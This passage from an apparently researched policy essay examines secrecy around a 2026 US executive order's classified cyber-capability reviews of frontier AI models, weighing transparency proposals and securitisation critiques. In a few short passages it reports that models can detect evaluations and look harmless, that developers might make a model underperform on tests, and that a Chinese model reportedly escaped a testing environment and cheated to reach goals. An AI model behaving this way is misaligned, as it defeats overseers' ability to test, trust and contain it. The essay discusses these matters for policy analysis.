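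Khanna's letter also shows how a published finding can help Congress question the government. In July, CAISI and UK AISI had released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna quoted the result and asked Lutnick what the department planned to do about it, which he could not do for the propaganda work because it was unpublished.

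### Favouritism

Protect Democracy and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two advocacy groups, were more troubled by secret review rules than by secret findings. Under the June order, officials decide which models need a review and help choose which organisations get early access. If outsiders do not know the criteria, they cannot tell a decision made for security reasons from one made to reward a friend or punish a critic, and an official who abuses the power is unlikely to be exposed.

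Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, makes this case for Protect Democracy, which sued to obtain the framework in September. He points to the administration's record of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. He still says that frontier models should undergo rigorous safety and security tests. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, also saw "a lot of sense" in tests that let banks and utilities repair their software before a capability spreads. But he did not want "any administration" to be able to block a model for political reasons and call it security. The centre later wrote to the White House asking for the framework, and Tim Harper, also of the centre, told CBS News that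 the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

The same worry came from the libertarian Cato Institute. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, noted that secrecy also hurts officials who behave well. When they approve a model people may suspect cronyism, and when they hold one back people may suspect a grudge, and the officials have nothing to show in their defence. He thought that secrecy defeated the purpose of the exercise, too. An outside evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims, and nobody can rely on an opinion they never hear. (He also asked whether a developer whose false safety claim had passed the review would still be liable for the damage. Nobody has given him an answer.)

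Secret rules can favour some companies even if no official means them to. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), only big companies had read the framework, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

None of these writers names a model that officials approved or held back under the August framework for political reasons. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that the government was willing to use a security label in a commercial dispute, but it happened months earlier and under other powers. The writers argue that secrecy gives officials the opportunity for such abuse. The lack of a proven case doesn't count for much against them, since secrecy would also hide the evidence. They want a list of criteria published, which carries little risk. The opportunity for abuse is a decent reason to do that, though it would be a poor reason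 to publish a working exploit.

### Security through obscurity

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most technical case for openness, and it was written before any of this happened. It grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's request to three scholars for advice on AI policy. The report mainly concerns what developers should disclose, but its reasoning about security applies just as well to a government.

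"Security through obscurity" is the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Computer scientists distrust it because attackers tend to find the weaknesses anyway, while people who could have fixed them never learn of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it will not work for AI either. They would publish general information about a model's risks, especially where someone has already demonstrated the same risk in another model. They would share details of a specific vulnerability first with those who can fix it, and then with everyone else.

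The statement that a model finds flaws in well-defended networks within hours is general information, and it added little new by the summer of 2026, since other companies' models reportedly had similar abilities. But the steps the model uses to get past one vendor's login page reveal a concrete vulnerability, and the vendor should hear of it before the public does.

One reason for disclosure is specific to AI. Researchers have shown that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too. An official who privately warns only one developer therefore leaves its competitors' customers exposed. Bommasani and colleagues want a system for routing such warnings to everyone affected.

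The comparison with software flaws is imperfect, however. A software flaw can be repaired, but defending against a model that can find flaws means repairing all the systems it might attack, and some of those will go unrepaired for years. The California report covers vague risks and concrete vulnerabilities, but it says little about the precise findings between them, for which the case for secrecy is strongest. An example is how much it costs to use a model to break into a whole class of hospital networks.

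Still, Bommasani and colleagues argue that society does not yet have to choose between openness and security, because the industry's practices are so immature that it could have more of one without giving up any of the other. They cite a 2024 index in which leading developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks. A government that withholds a seven-page procedural document could arguably also be more open without becoming less secure. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's three leaders, had also argued, in the 2024 paper he co-wrote, that the government needs secret data for some of its own evaluations. He evidently saw no contradiction between the two positions, and there need not be one if officials can separate what they publish from what they keep secret.

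### How export law handled encryption

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks American export law shows how to make that separation. She concedes that governments can reasonably review frontier models before release, as they have long done with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. But she objects to a review that depends on officials' discretion, and therefore on relationships.

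An encryption key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, while a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, roughly 65,000 times as many. American export controls today apply to keys longer than 56 bits for the most common kind of cipher.

A software company that wanted to sell abroad could therefore proceed as follows:

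1. It read the key length off its own design, before it had written much of the product.
2. It compared that number with the published limit.
3. If its key was longer, it knew that the controls applied and that it had to deal with the authorities.
4. Officials then assessed the product by methods that they never showed to the company.

The government kept secret what mattered most to it, which was the list of ciphers its codebreakers could defeat and how they did it. The published limit revealed a little, because a foreign reader could guess that Washington worried less about products below it, perhaps because it could read their messages. The government accepted this in return for a rule that thousands of companies could follow without asking. Controls on computer hardware work in much the same way, using public measures such as processor speed as a first screen.

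### What a rule for AI would say

De Mooy turns the precedent into five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress ought to be able to answer. The same five appear in a framework that The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit which she advises, released on the day her article came out, so the two do not count as independent support. Her answers are fairly concrete:

1. What makes a model covered? The rule would name the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the process by which the NSA director decides.
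2. How long can a review last? The June order allows up to 30 days, but in her reading leaves open when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
3. Who gets early access? Roughly 100 organisations had it by August, and officials had published no criteria for joining them.
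4. What can a developer do about a decision that it thinks is wrong? It would receive the evidence and the reasoning in writing, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public learn? Officials would publish yearly figures on the models they had reviewed, the time taken and the outcomes, and would announce any restriction promptly, with its basis.

She would also limit officials to five options. They could let a release proceed, attach conditions, allow a limited deployment, delay for a set time to gather evidence, or restrict the model under a named law.

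Suppose the published rule covers any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used operating systems without human help. A developer submits such a model on 1 March. Officials must pick a decision from the list by 31 March. They choose release with conditions and give the developer their reasons. At the end of the year, public readers learn that the government reviewed one model, took 30 days and attached conditions. They do not learn which tasks the model attempted, which systems it broke into, which flaws it found or what score would have kept it out of the review. De Mooy would let the government classify specific technical findings, but never the existence, length or outcome of a review.

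The scheme would address most of the complaint about favouritism, since a rejected company could compare its treatment with a published standard. It would do much less for a hospital deciding how urgently to replace its old software. The hospital needs to know what models can do, which yearly statistics on reviews would not show. Budd wanted CAISI to provide that information. The two proposals are compatible, because CAISI could publish unclassified findings while the NSA ran a classified review under public rules. Budd comes close to proposing this by asking in the letter that the two bodies work together.

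Some critics who wanted far more openness also accepted a secret benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) granted that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but she objected to the lack of oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. De Mooy would also require officials who failed to report to notify an inspector general or Congress. If they kept failing to report, the review would lapse until legislators renewed it.

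### Who checks a secret test

Public rules don't help if the secret test is flawed. Mingyan Liu discusses this problem in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), noting that under the June order the NSA director helps set the standard for covered frontier models and also decides which models meet it. No outsider has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake.

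Liu's remedy is for the Defense Department to designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work almost entirely for the government. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

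She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, so a company that operates part of the power grid, for example, could check whether it qualified. This is the easier of her proposals to defend, because an adversary would probably gain little from reading the criteria.

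The assessors would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but hardly independent of the Defense Department, which pays them and includes the NSA. A laboratory would need some courage to tell its main customer that the NSA's benchmark was worthless. The assessors would probably be good at catching technical errors but less good at resisting political pressure. Liu admits that using them would also take time, and a 30-day review has little to spare. But Federation of American Scientists readers who accept all the administration's reasons for secrecy could still support the plan, because it reveals no finding to anyone without a clearance.

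### Bits are easier to count than capabilities

The obvious weakness of the encryption precedent is that engineers can agree on the number of bits in a key, but there is no such agreement about what makes a model dangerous at hacking. In June, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks publicly interpreted the trigger, writing that the framework was meant for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for "incremental version numbers" (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). This gives developers little guidance. If a developer releases five models in a row, each of which solves a tenth more hacking tasks than the one before, the last will solve about 60 percent more than the model the developer started with, even though no single release was an obvious step-change.

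Bommasani and colleagues explain that a threshold works better when people know the quantity early, can measure it easily, and can have outsiders verify it. Key length does well on all three criteria. A hacking score does badly because it exists only once the model does, testers disagree about how to measure it, and outsiders cannot reproduce it if the tasks are secret. Publishing the classified threshold would therefore reduce, but not remove, the uncertainty for developers that Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether their model will face review, which a capability threshold alone does not allow.

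A model's score also depends on the system around it, whereas a 128-bit encryption key is the same length in any program. De Mooy herself points out that risk increasingly comes from systems of several models that pass work to one another, and that it depends on the tools and permissions those models have. A benchmark for a single model does not measure this risk.

She proposes two steps in reply. Developers would learn early from a crude public threshold that a review is likely, and a classified test of capability would then settle the matter. Training compute, which Biden's 2023 order used, is still the measure usually proposed for the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues reach nearly the same view, that compute may serve as a first filter but should not be used alone. Both recognize that a developer can stay just below the line, find a more efficient way to train, or add abilities after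 the main training run at little cost. De Mooy would therefore have officials also consider changes made after training, whether the developer releases the weights, how widely people use the model and what incidents they report.

European law already does something similar. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It also publishes other criteria, such as the number of business users, and lets a panel of scientists flag risky models that fall below the threshold.

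This reply seems to succeed, but it brings back some of the discretion she wanted to remove. Each factor that officials may consider makes their decision harder to predict, and with enough factors they could justify almost any decision. The result would be much vaguer than a key length, but a developer would still learn more from it than from a framework it has never seen.

### Gaming a public threshold

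The other objection is that companies will find ways around a published threshold. They might train just below the compute limit, present a large advance as a minor update, or teach a model to do badly on the tests. In a voluntary system, a company could also say that the rule does not cover it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a policy applies to them, it may fail because so many do nothing.

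Proponents can answer that the tasks themselves would stay secret, but secrecy is not complete protection. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, so a dangerous model might look harmless even on a secret test.

The companies most able to exploit a secret threshold can work out roughly where it is. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models scored. If a large developer submits three models over a year, which score 40, 55 and 70 on its own internal hacking tests, and the NSA designates only the last, the developer learns roughly where the threshold lies. A start-up with its first model would not know, and neither would the academics and journalists who might otherwise notice if the developer held its next model to 65 to avoid designation. The June order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments,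 and never sharing scores would make the developer's estimate less precise. But the director cannot hide the designation itself from the developer, because the government has to ask the developer for the model.

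## The case against treating AI policy as security policy

De Mooy and Budd accepted that security officials should help review frontier models, and argued about what the government should publish. Other critics object to treating AI policy as security policy at all. They think it leads to secrecy, leaves decisions to fewer people, and draws attention away from harms that involve no foreign enemy.

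### What the theory of securitisation predicts

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean moving an issue out of ordinary politics by declaring it a threat to survival. Ole Wæver, in the 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, described "security" as a speech act. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and similarly a government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* lists three ingredients of securitisation: a perceived existential threat, a sense of urgency and a readiness to bypass the usual norms.

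The theory predicts that a small elite will gain control of the issue and may use it for its own ends. It also predicts that people will start to think in terms of attack and defence, with the state as the defender. Wæver doubted that this way of thinking helped with environmental problems, because security has traditionally been a contest of wills and pollution is mostly unintended.

Security agencies can classify what they know and restrict who takes part, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out, whereas published research and open-source software make an issue harder to securitise. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, adds that officials who see AI as an arena of rivalry come to regard disclosure of a model's design or training data as a vulnerability. If so, publication helps keep AI within ordinary politics, and people who want it to stay there have a reason to defend publishing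 even findings that are of little use.

A declaration of threat can also fail. *High vs. Low AGI* stresses that it succeeds only if the public, legislators or other affected groups accept it. Wæver's example of failure is eastern Europe in 1989, when the ruling elites lost confidence in their own claims and nobody would step forward to call for order.

However, the theory cannot distinguish a well-founded warning from a bad one, because Wæver holds that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but explains little of what governments then do, which depends on their institutions.

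### Regulation as surrender

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, is concerned with a particular use of the framing. He teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, and he examines how talk of an AI race became an argument against regulation. The reasoning he attacks goes like this:

1. The country that leads in AI will be safer than its rivals.
2. Safety rules slow developers down.
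3. Each month of speed is worth more to national security than the risks that oversight would remove.
4. A government should therefore win the race first and regulate afterwards.

He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Anyone who accepts it will see a proposal for safety testing as a way to let China win, and leniency as, in his words, "the only patriotic option". The rules at risk include disclosure requirements, without which the public learns only what developers choose to tell it.

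His best evidence that companies adopted this language comes from their March 2025 submissions on Trump's AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted a national framework focused on security, with federal law overriding state laws on frontier models. Amazon said that open markets served the country's security best.

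These submissions are better evidence of what companies thought would persuade the administration than of what they believed. Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted the phrase in its submission. Not everyone asked for less oversight. Anthropic also endorsed American dominance but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. According to Just Security, the Center for Democracy and Technology called for an independent body to monitor the government's own use of AI in national security and intelligence.

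Abiri argues that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first improves security more than it harms it. He offers the most data on the first. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

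The MMLU figure probably overstates the change. When the best models all score close to full marks, the gap between them has to be small, even if their other abilities differ. Rosen and Covino's estimate of seven to eight months in 2026 is a better guide, and it still supports Abiri's view that leads last months, not decades. But a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because a bank may need that long to repair its software. Abiri accepts that a temporary lead might justify the sacrifice if it let a country secure its critical infrastructure, but he thinks that racing without safeguards mostly spreads the danger.

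The "mutually" in his title refers to China, where he finds a narrower version of the same reasoning. In July 2023 Beijing dropped blanket licensing from its draft rules on generative AI but kept its political content controls and security assessments. When one country hurries, the other has a reason to hurry too, and both end up less safe. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay, makes a related argument about "Situational Awareness", the manuscript that urged the government to lock down AI laboratories. It argues that Aschenbrenner's story of a national contest makes the dangerous world he describes more likely, and contrasts that story with treating AI as a threat to all of humanity.

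### Who decides, and which harms count

In June 2026, after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Louise Marie Hurel published *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. She objects that a few officials and companies now decide who may use frontier models, when and on what terms, by criteria that outsiders cannot see. She does not deny that the models matter to national security.

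She expects this to have three bad effects. Access will fragment because each developer and government will invent its own tiers. Other countries will be left out and may turn to their own models or to open Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen was already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The government will also be able to capture developers one at a time, since a company that bargains alone has little power to refuse.

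Hurel compares the June order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Act sets out these powers publicly, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. Security officials can therefore have access to models without every access decision being secret. The comparison is slightly generous to Europe because, by her own account, the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining the term.

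Amos Toh, a senior counsel at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Trump's 2019 AI order stressed public trust, civil liberties and privacy alongside security, and Biden's 2023 order covered workers' rights, bias and fraud, according to an article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet. The June 2026 order adds no such safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. Hickok notes that the order gives the government privileged access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people, without discussing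 what that means for their privacy.

It is less clear that the security framing caused the omissions. Biden's order invoked a defence statute but also covered civil rights. Trump revoked it in January 2025, long before the cyber review existed, and his administration might have neglected consumer protection regardless of its views on hackers. Wæver's account of security as a contest of wills explains part of the pattern better. The Associated Press describes a recent case in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Such a case need not involve an adversary, so an official looking for enemies may not see it as his responsibility.

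### Security officials and open models

The policy writer Anton Leicht changed his mind about how much of a security takeover of AI anyone could prevent. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published in March 2025, he argued that a takeover was far from inevitable and that people who predicted it were helping to bring it about. Some had a motive, since established developers would gain protection from new rivals, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one safer. He warned that secrecy would weaken expert criticism, because officials could reply that the critics didn't know what the models could do.

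By August 2026, Leicht thought AI policy would become security policy anyway. In *Locked Down*, he calls his new position "optimistic fatalism". He thought the risks had become real and did not believe states would leave such a technology in private hands.

He thinks the clash between security officials and developers is appearing first over open-weights models. As he tells it, officials accepted the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic had shown them its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. This will not work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards by training it further. Officials can then ask of closed models whether a rival could train a copy on the model's answers, a customer could find a jailbreak, or a thief could steal the weights from a data centre. An honest developer can only say that these things are unlikely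 or would take time, which won't reassure an official who expects to be blamed for a disaster. Restrictions that may each be sensible could together close off most public access.

Leicht is also less hopeful than De Mooy about the precedent of encryption. He thinks governments failed to contain encryption because the technology was so elusive, whereas frontier AI depends on chips and huge data centres that a state can watch. He describes the later stages of a lockdown as a forecast, and in August officials were still only "flirting with" restrictions on open models. He has more evidence for the early stage. He says the government stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, although no law required either company to obey.

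### Whether the framing blocks control or brings it

Abiri says the security framing prevents the government from controlling AI companies, while Hurel, Toh and Leicht say it has given the executive too much control over them. Both complaints can be true because the framing combines the aims of keeping a lead over China and protecting the state from attack, which call for different policies.

Until spring 2026, US policymakers mostly put keeping a lead in AI ahead of protection against attack. Trump dismissed Biden's requirements as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China, though it never became law. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, policymakers gave more weight to protection against attack. The June order followed, and then the export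 directive against Anthropic.

Abiri's account does not predict that last step. If officials cared only about staying ahead, they would hardly have driven two of the country's best models off the market. But by regulation he meant general rules that bind every developer, and those still hadn't arrived. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* observes that the administration was governing AI through cybersecurity, procurement and similar means rather than a regulatory regime. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

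The lack of a statute also strengthens executive discretion. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) discusses what happens if officials still object to a model after 30 days. The developer is formally allowed to release it, but would risk a legal and financial backlash. Under a proper statute, officials would have to show that the model met some legal test, and the company could contest their decision. The race argument helped prevent such a statute, so the executive had to improvise when the danger became urgent.

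Critics of executive control can overstate how much changed in June. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order might make little difference to them. The export directive was far more drastic, but Anthropic's models were available again by the end of the month, after experts had protested. In securitisation theory's terms, an important audience had not accepted the claim of an emergency.

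### What measured capability changes

The best reply to all these critics is that by spring 2026 UK AISI's tests and the flaws that Mythos Preview had found made the danger concrete. Somebody had to check military and intelligence networks for similar flaws, and a consumer protection agency could not have done it. RUSI's earlier commentary *AI and Cyber* warned against "premature securitisation" and recommended studying concrete scenarios instead, which was sensible advice when the danger was largely conjecture. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* took the order as a sign that the federal government no longer regarded frontier AI as an abstract future risk.

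Security concerns also led an administration opposed to regulation to order a federal review of frontier models before release, which other arguments had not achieved. It was the first such review the administration had set up by presidential order. Matthew Ferren, in CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, called this a good start but wanted a more robust policy. Security officials also wanted more than speed. The memorandum on military and intelligence use that Trump signed three days after the order required rigorous testing of AI systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this as a departure from earlier guidance. Leicht's 2025 remark about Republicans and strategic technology proved a fair prediction.

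This is a good answer to anyone who wants security officials kept out of AI policy, but few of these critics want that. Leicht would have civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators share the work, so that the intelligence agencies cannot claim that only they understand it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to set testing standards. Hurel wants published criteria for reviews and trusted partners, and wants the government to justify its access by the usual principles of information security, such as taking no more than the task requires. She asks whether 30 days is the minimum that a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The cut from 90 days in the May draft suggests that the period was negotiated.

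## What governments stopped publishing and what they went on publishing

The 30 days that Hurel questioned come from section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Journalists have often misreported who sees a new model first under this provision and whether a developer may refuse to show it.

### Section 3 of the June order

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models for review. He assigned the work to the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the two directors acting for their cabinet secretaries. They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce.

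The tests have to produce a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. Trump left "such a determination" to the NSA director, after consultation with Cairncross, Kratsios and others. Read strictly, those words refer to choosing the threshold. But the order doesn't assign anyone else to decide whether a particular model exceeds it, so Liu assumed that the director does both. The three agencies jointly decide when to show assessments to developers and researchers. In his letter of 26 June, Budd treats that decision as the NSA director's alone, which goes slightly beyond the text (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

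In section 3, Trump described only the testing process as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified too, which is a natural reading because the classified process produces the threshold. Trump did not describe the voluntary framework as classified, and that omission later became important in court.

Under the framework, developers can ask officials whether a model still under development is covered. They can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported this timing correctly on the day Trump signed the order. But Axios described the period as 30 days before models are "released",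 and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described it as 30 days before their "wider release".

The order lets officials have a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and sets no date for public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 31 March and to the public on 1 June, officials can have it from 1 March. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, officials would first see the model on 2 May, a month after the banks.

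Officials cannot use the order to make a developer take part, either. Roll Call reported that the administration had considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. Section 3 expressly authorises no compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. Yet *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the framework as a way to evaluate which models "can be released". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over the framework, accused the executive branch of deciding which models may be released, when and to whom. Something close to that happened in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, but the order itself gives officials no power to refuse a release.

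An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, makes a better case for calling the review mandatory. It suggests that a developer who declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so participation may prove closer to mandatory in practice. The disclaimer about licences is also weaker than it looks, because it limits only section 3 and Trump left the agencies' other powers intact. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer who thought the review had become a licence would need some other law to challenge it.

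Section 3 contains no instruction to stop publishing findings. It doesn't mention CAISI, and it calls for tests of cyber capability only, so it doesn't apply to results about biology, chemistry or propaganda.

### The pause at CAISI

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. No official has given that as the reason, and the White House has never published the instruction. Huston replied to the Journal without denying the instruction.

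According to Gizmodo, some officials disliked the arrangement because they believed the order assigned work CAISI already did to a new group. The Journal's sources expected the centre to keep evaluating models and to share its results within the government, so officials had stopped only the publication of findings.

The number of evaluations CAISI completed is therefore a poor measure of how much the public lost. The figure "more than 40" is sometimes given for the centre's work, but an evaluation can be complete without anyone outside the government reading it. Budd's letter cites two published evaluations, both on DeepSeek, one from September 2025 and one on the V4 Pro model from 1 May 2026. If those are typical, the public had mostly been reading about Chinese models, and it lost less information about American ones in the pause than the headlines implied. But Budd was making a point about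 Chinese products, so he may have picked the reports that supported it.

The pause outlasted the reason given for it. The White House said it had met Section 3's 1 August deadline, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its research. Officials could reply that implementation continues, because the order tells them to maintain the testing process as well as develop it, but then the pause would have no natural end.

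In April the administration removed the centre's new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In a letter released by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then became the centre's acting director and still held both posts in November. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and asked why.

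In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press (AP). Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

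The June direction explains the change better than CAISI's loss of two directors in four months. A small agency might publish little after such turnover, even with permission, but CAISI issued its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, soon after Burns left, so the turnover didn't prevent it from publishing.

### What still appeared

CAISI and UK AISI released their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, some weeks after the reported direction. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. This finding is about whether the model refuses requests to attack a computer, not how often its attacks succeed. It can help a company decide whether to adopt Kimi K3, but a criminal who has already downloaded the model could learn the same thing in an afternoon of experiments.

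In August an outside researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. Khanna quoted him as saying that the model pursues a goal "by any means necessary" and lacks guardrails to stop it cheating.

It is unclear why the joint assessment was still published. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to examine. Or they may have found it awkward to suppress work that a foreign government had half done and could publish by itself. Both explanations fit, and one joint paper isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

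Khanna's complaint about propaganda suggests a narrower restriction than a ban on reports. According to the press accounts he relied on, CAISI kept publishing evaluations of Chinese models but stopped including findings on manipulated content. Such propaganda has no obvious connection to the hacking and biological weapons that reportedly worried officials in June, and readers in Beijing already know what Chinese censors require. If officials had a security reason for dropping these findings, it must be a different one, and they haven't given it.

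Publication had become rarer and more selective since June, but it continued in the autumn. The DualChem benchmark appeared in October. In November the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published a report that gave its findings but withheld its methods. The government once made much the same division for encryption.

### The framework that officials kept to themselves

The White House announced on Monday 3 August that the framework was complete, but declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that, according to Nolan, also included Meta and Nvidia.

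Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports some of the framework's contents, as described by people briefed on those meetings. The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

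If that account is right, the framework departs from the order. Trump had defined a covered frontier model only by a classified threshold of cyber capability. He had not excluded open models or mentioned other kinds of security risk. A developer who had read only the order would therefore wrongly assume that an open model above the threshold was covered, even if it guessed the threshold correctly. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) appeared a day after the Axios report, so even people who had seen the framework could not be sure how long the exclusion would last.

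Officials also encouraged companies to share models close to public release instead of early versions, according to Axios. Test results are then more likely to apply to the finished product, since an early version may behave differently. But this leaves the gap that worried Rosen and Covino, because a company may never prepare an undisclosed model for release. The order's wording, "model(s) under development", would have allowed officials to examine models earlier.

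Several parties requested the document. In August a group of senators sent a letter asking the administration to provide within 30 days an unclassified account of its policy on limiting access to models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They would accept a classified annex. In September a coalition argued in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that members of Congress needed the framework to write guardrails for frontier AI into law. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation also filed a records request. On 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the document.

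### GOLD EAGLE

The June order also called for a clearinghouse, a central office that would collect reports of software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteered to take part. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and claimed that it had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities. The White House did not name any participating company, publish the terms of participation or cite a legal basis.

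Critics asked to see only the rules and the list of members, not the flaws themselves. Congress had a practical reason to want this information, because it had to decide whether to extend a law for the sake of a programme whose terms it had not read. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government and one another. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and, after two short extensions, was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official conceded at the launch of GOLD EAGLE that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) also cites reporting that raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of the clearinghouse and the funding of its main computer system.

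### The records lawsuit

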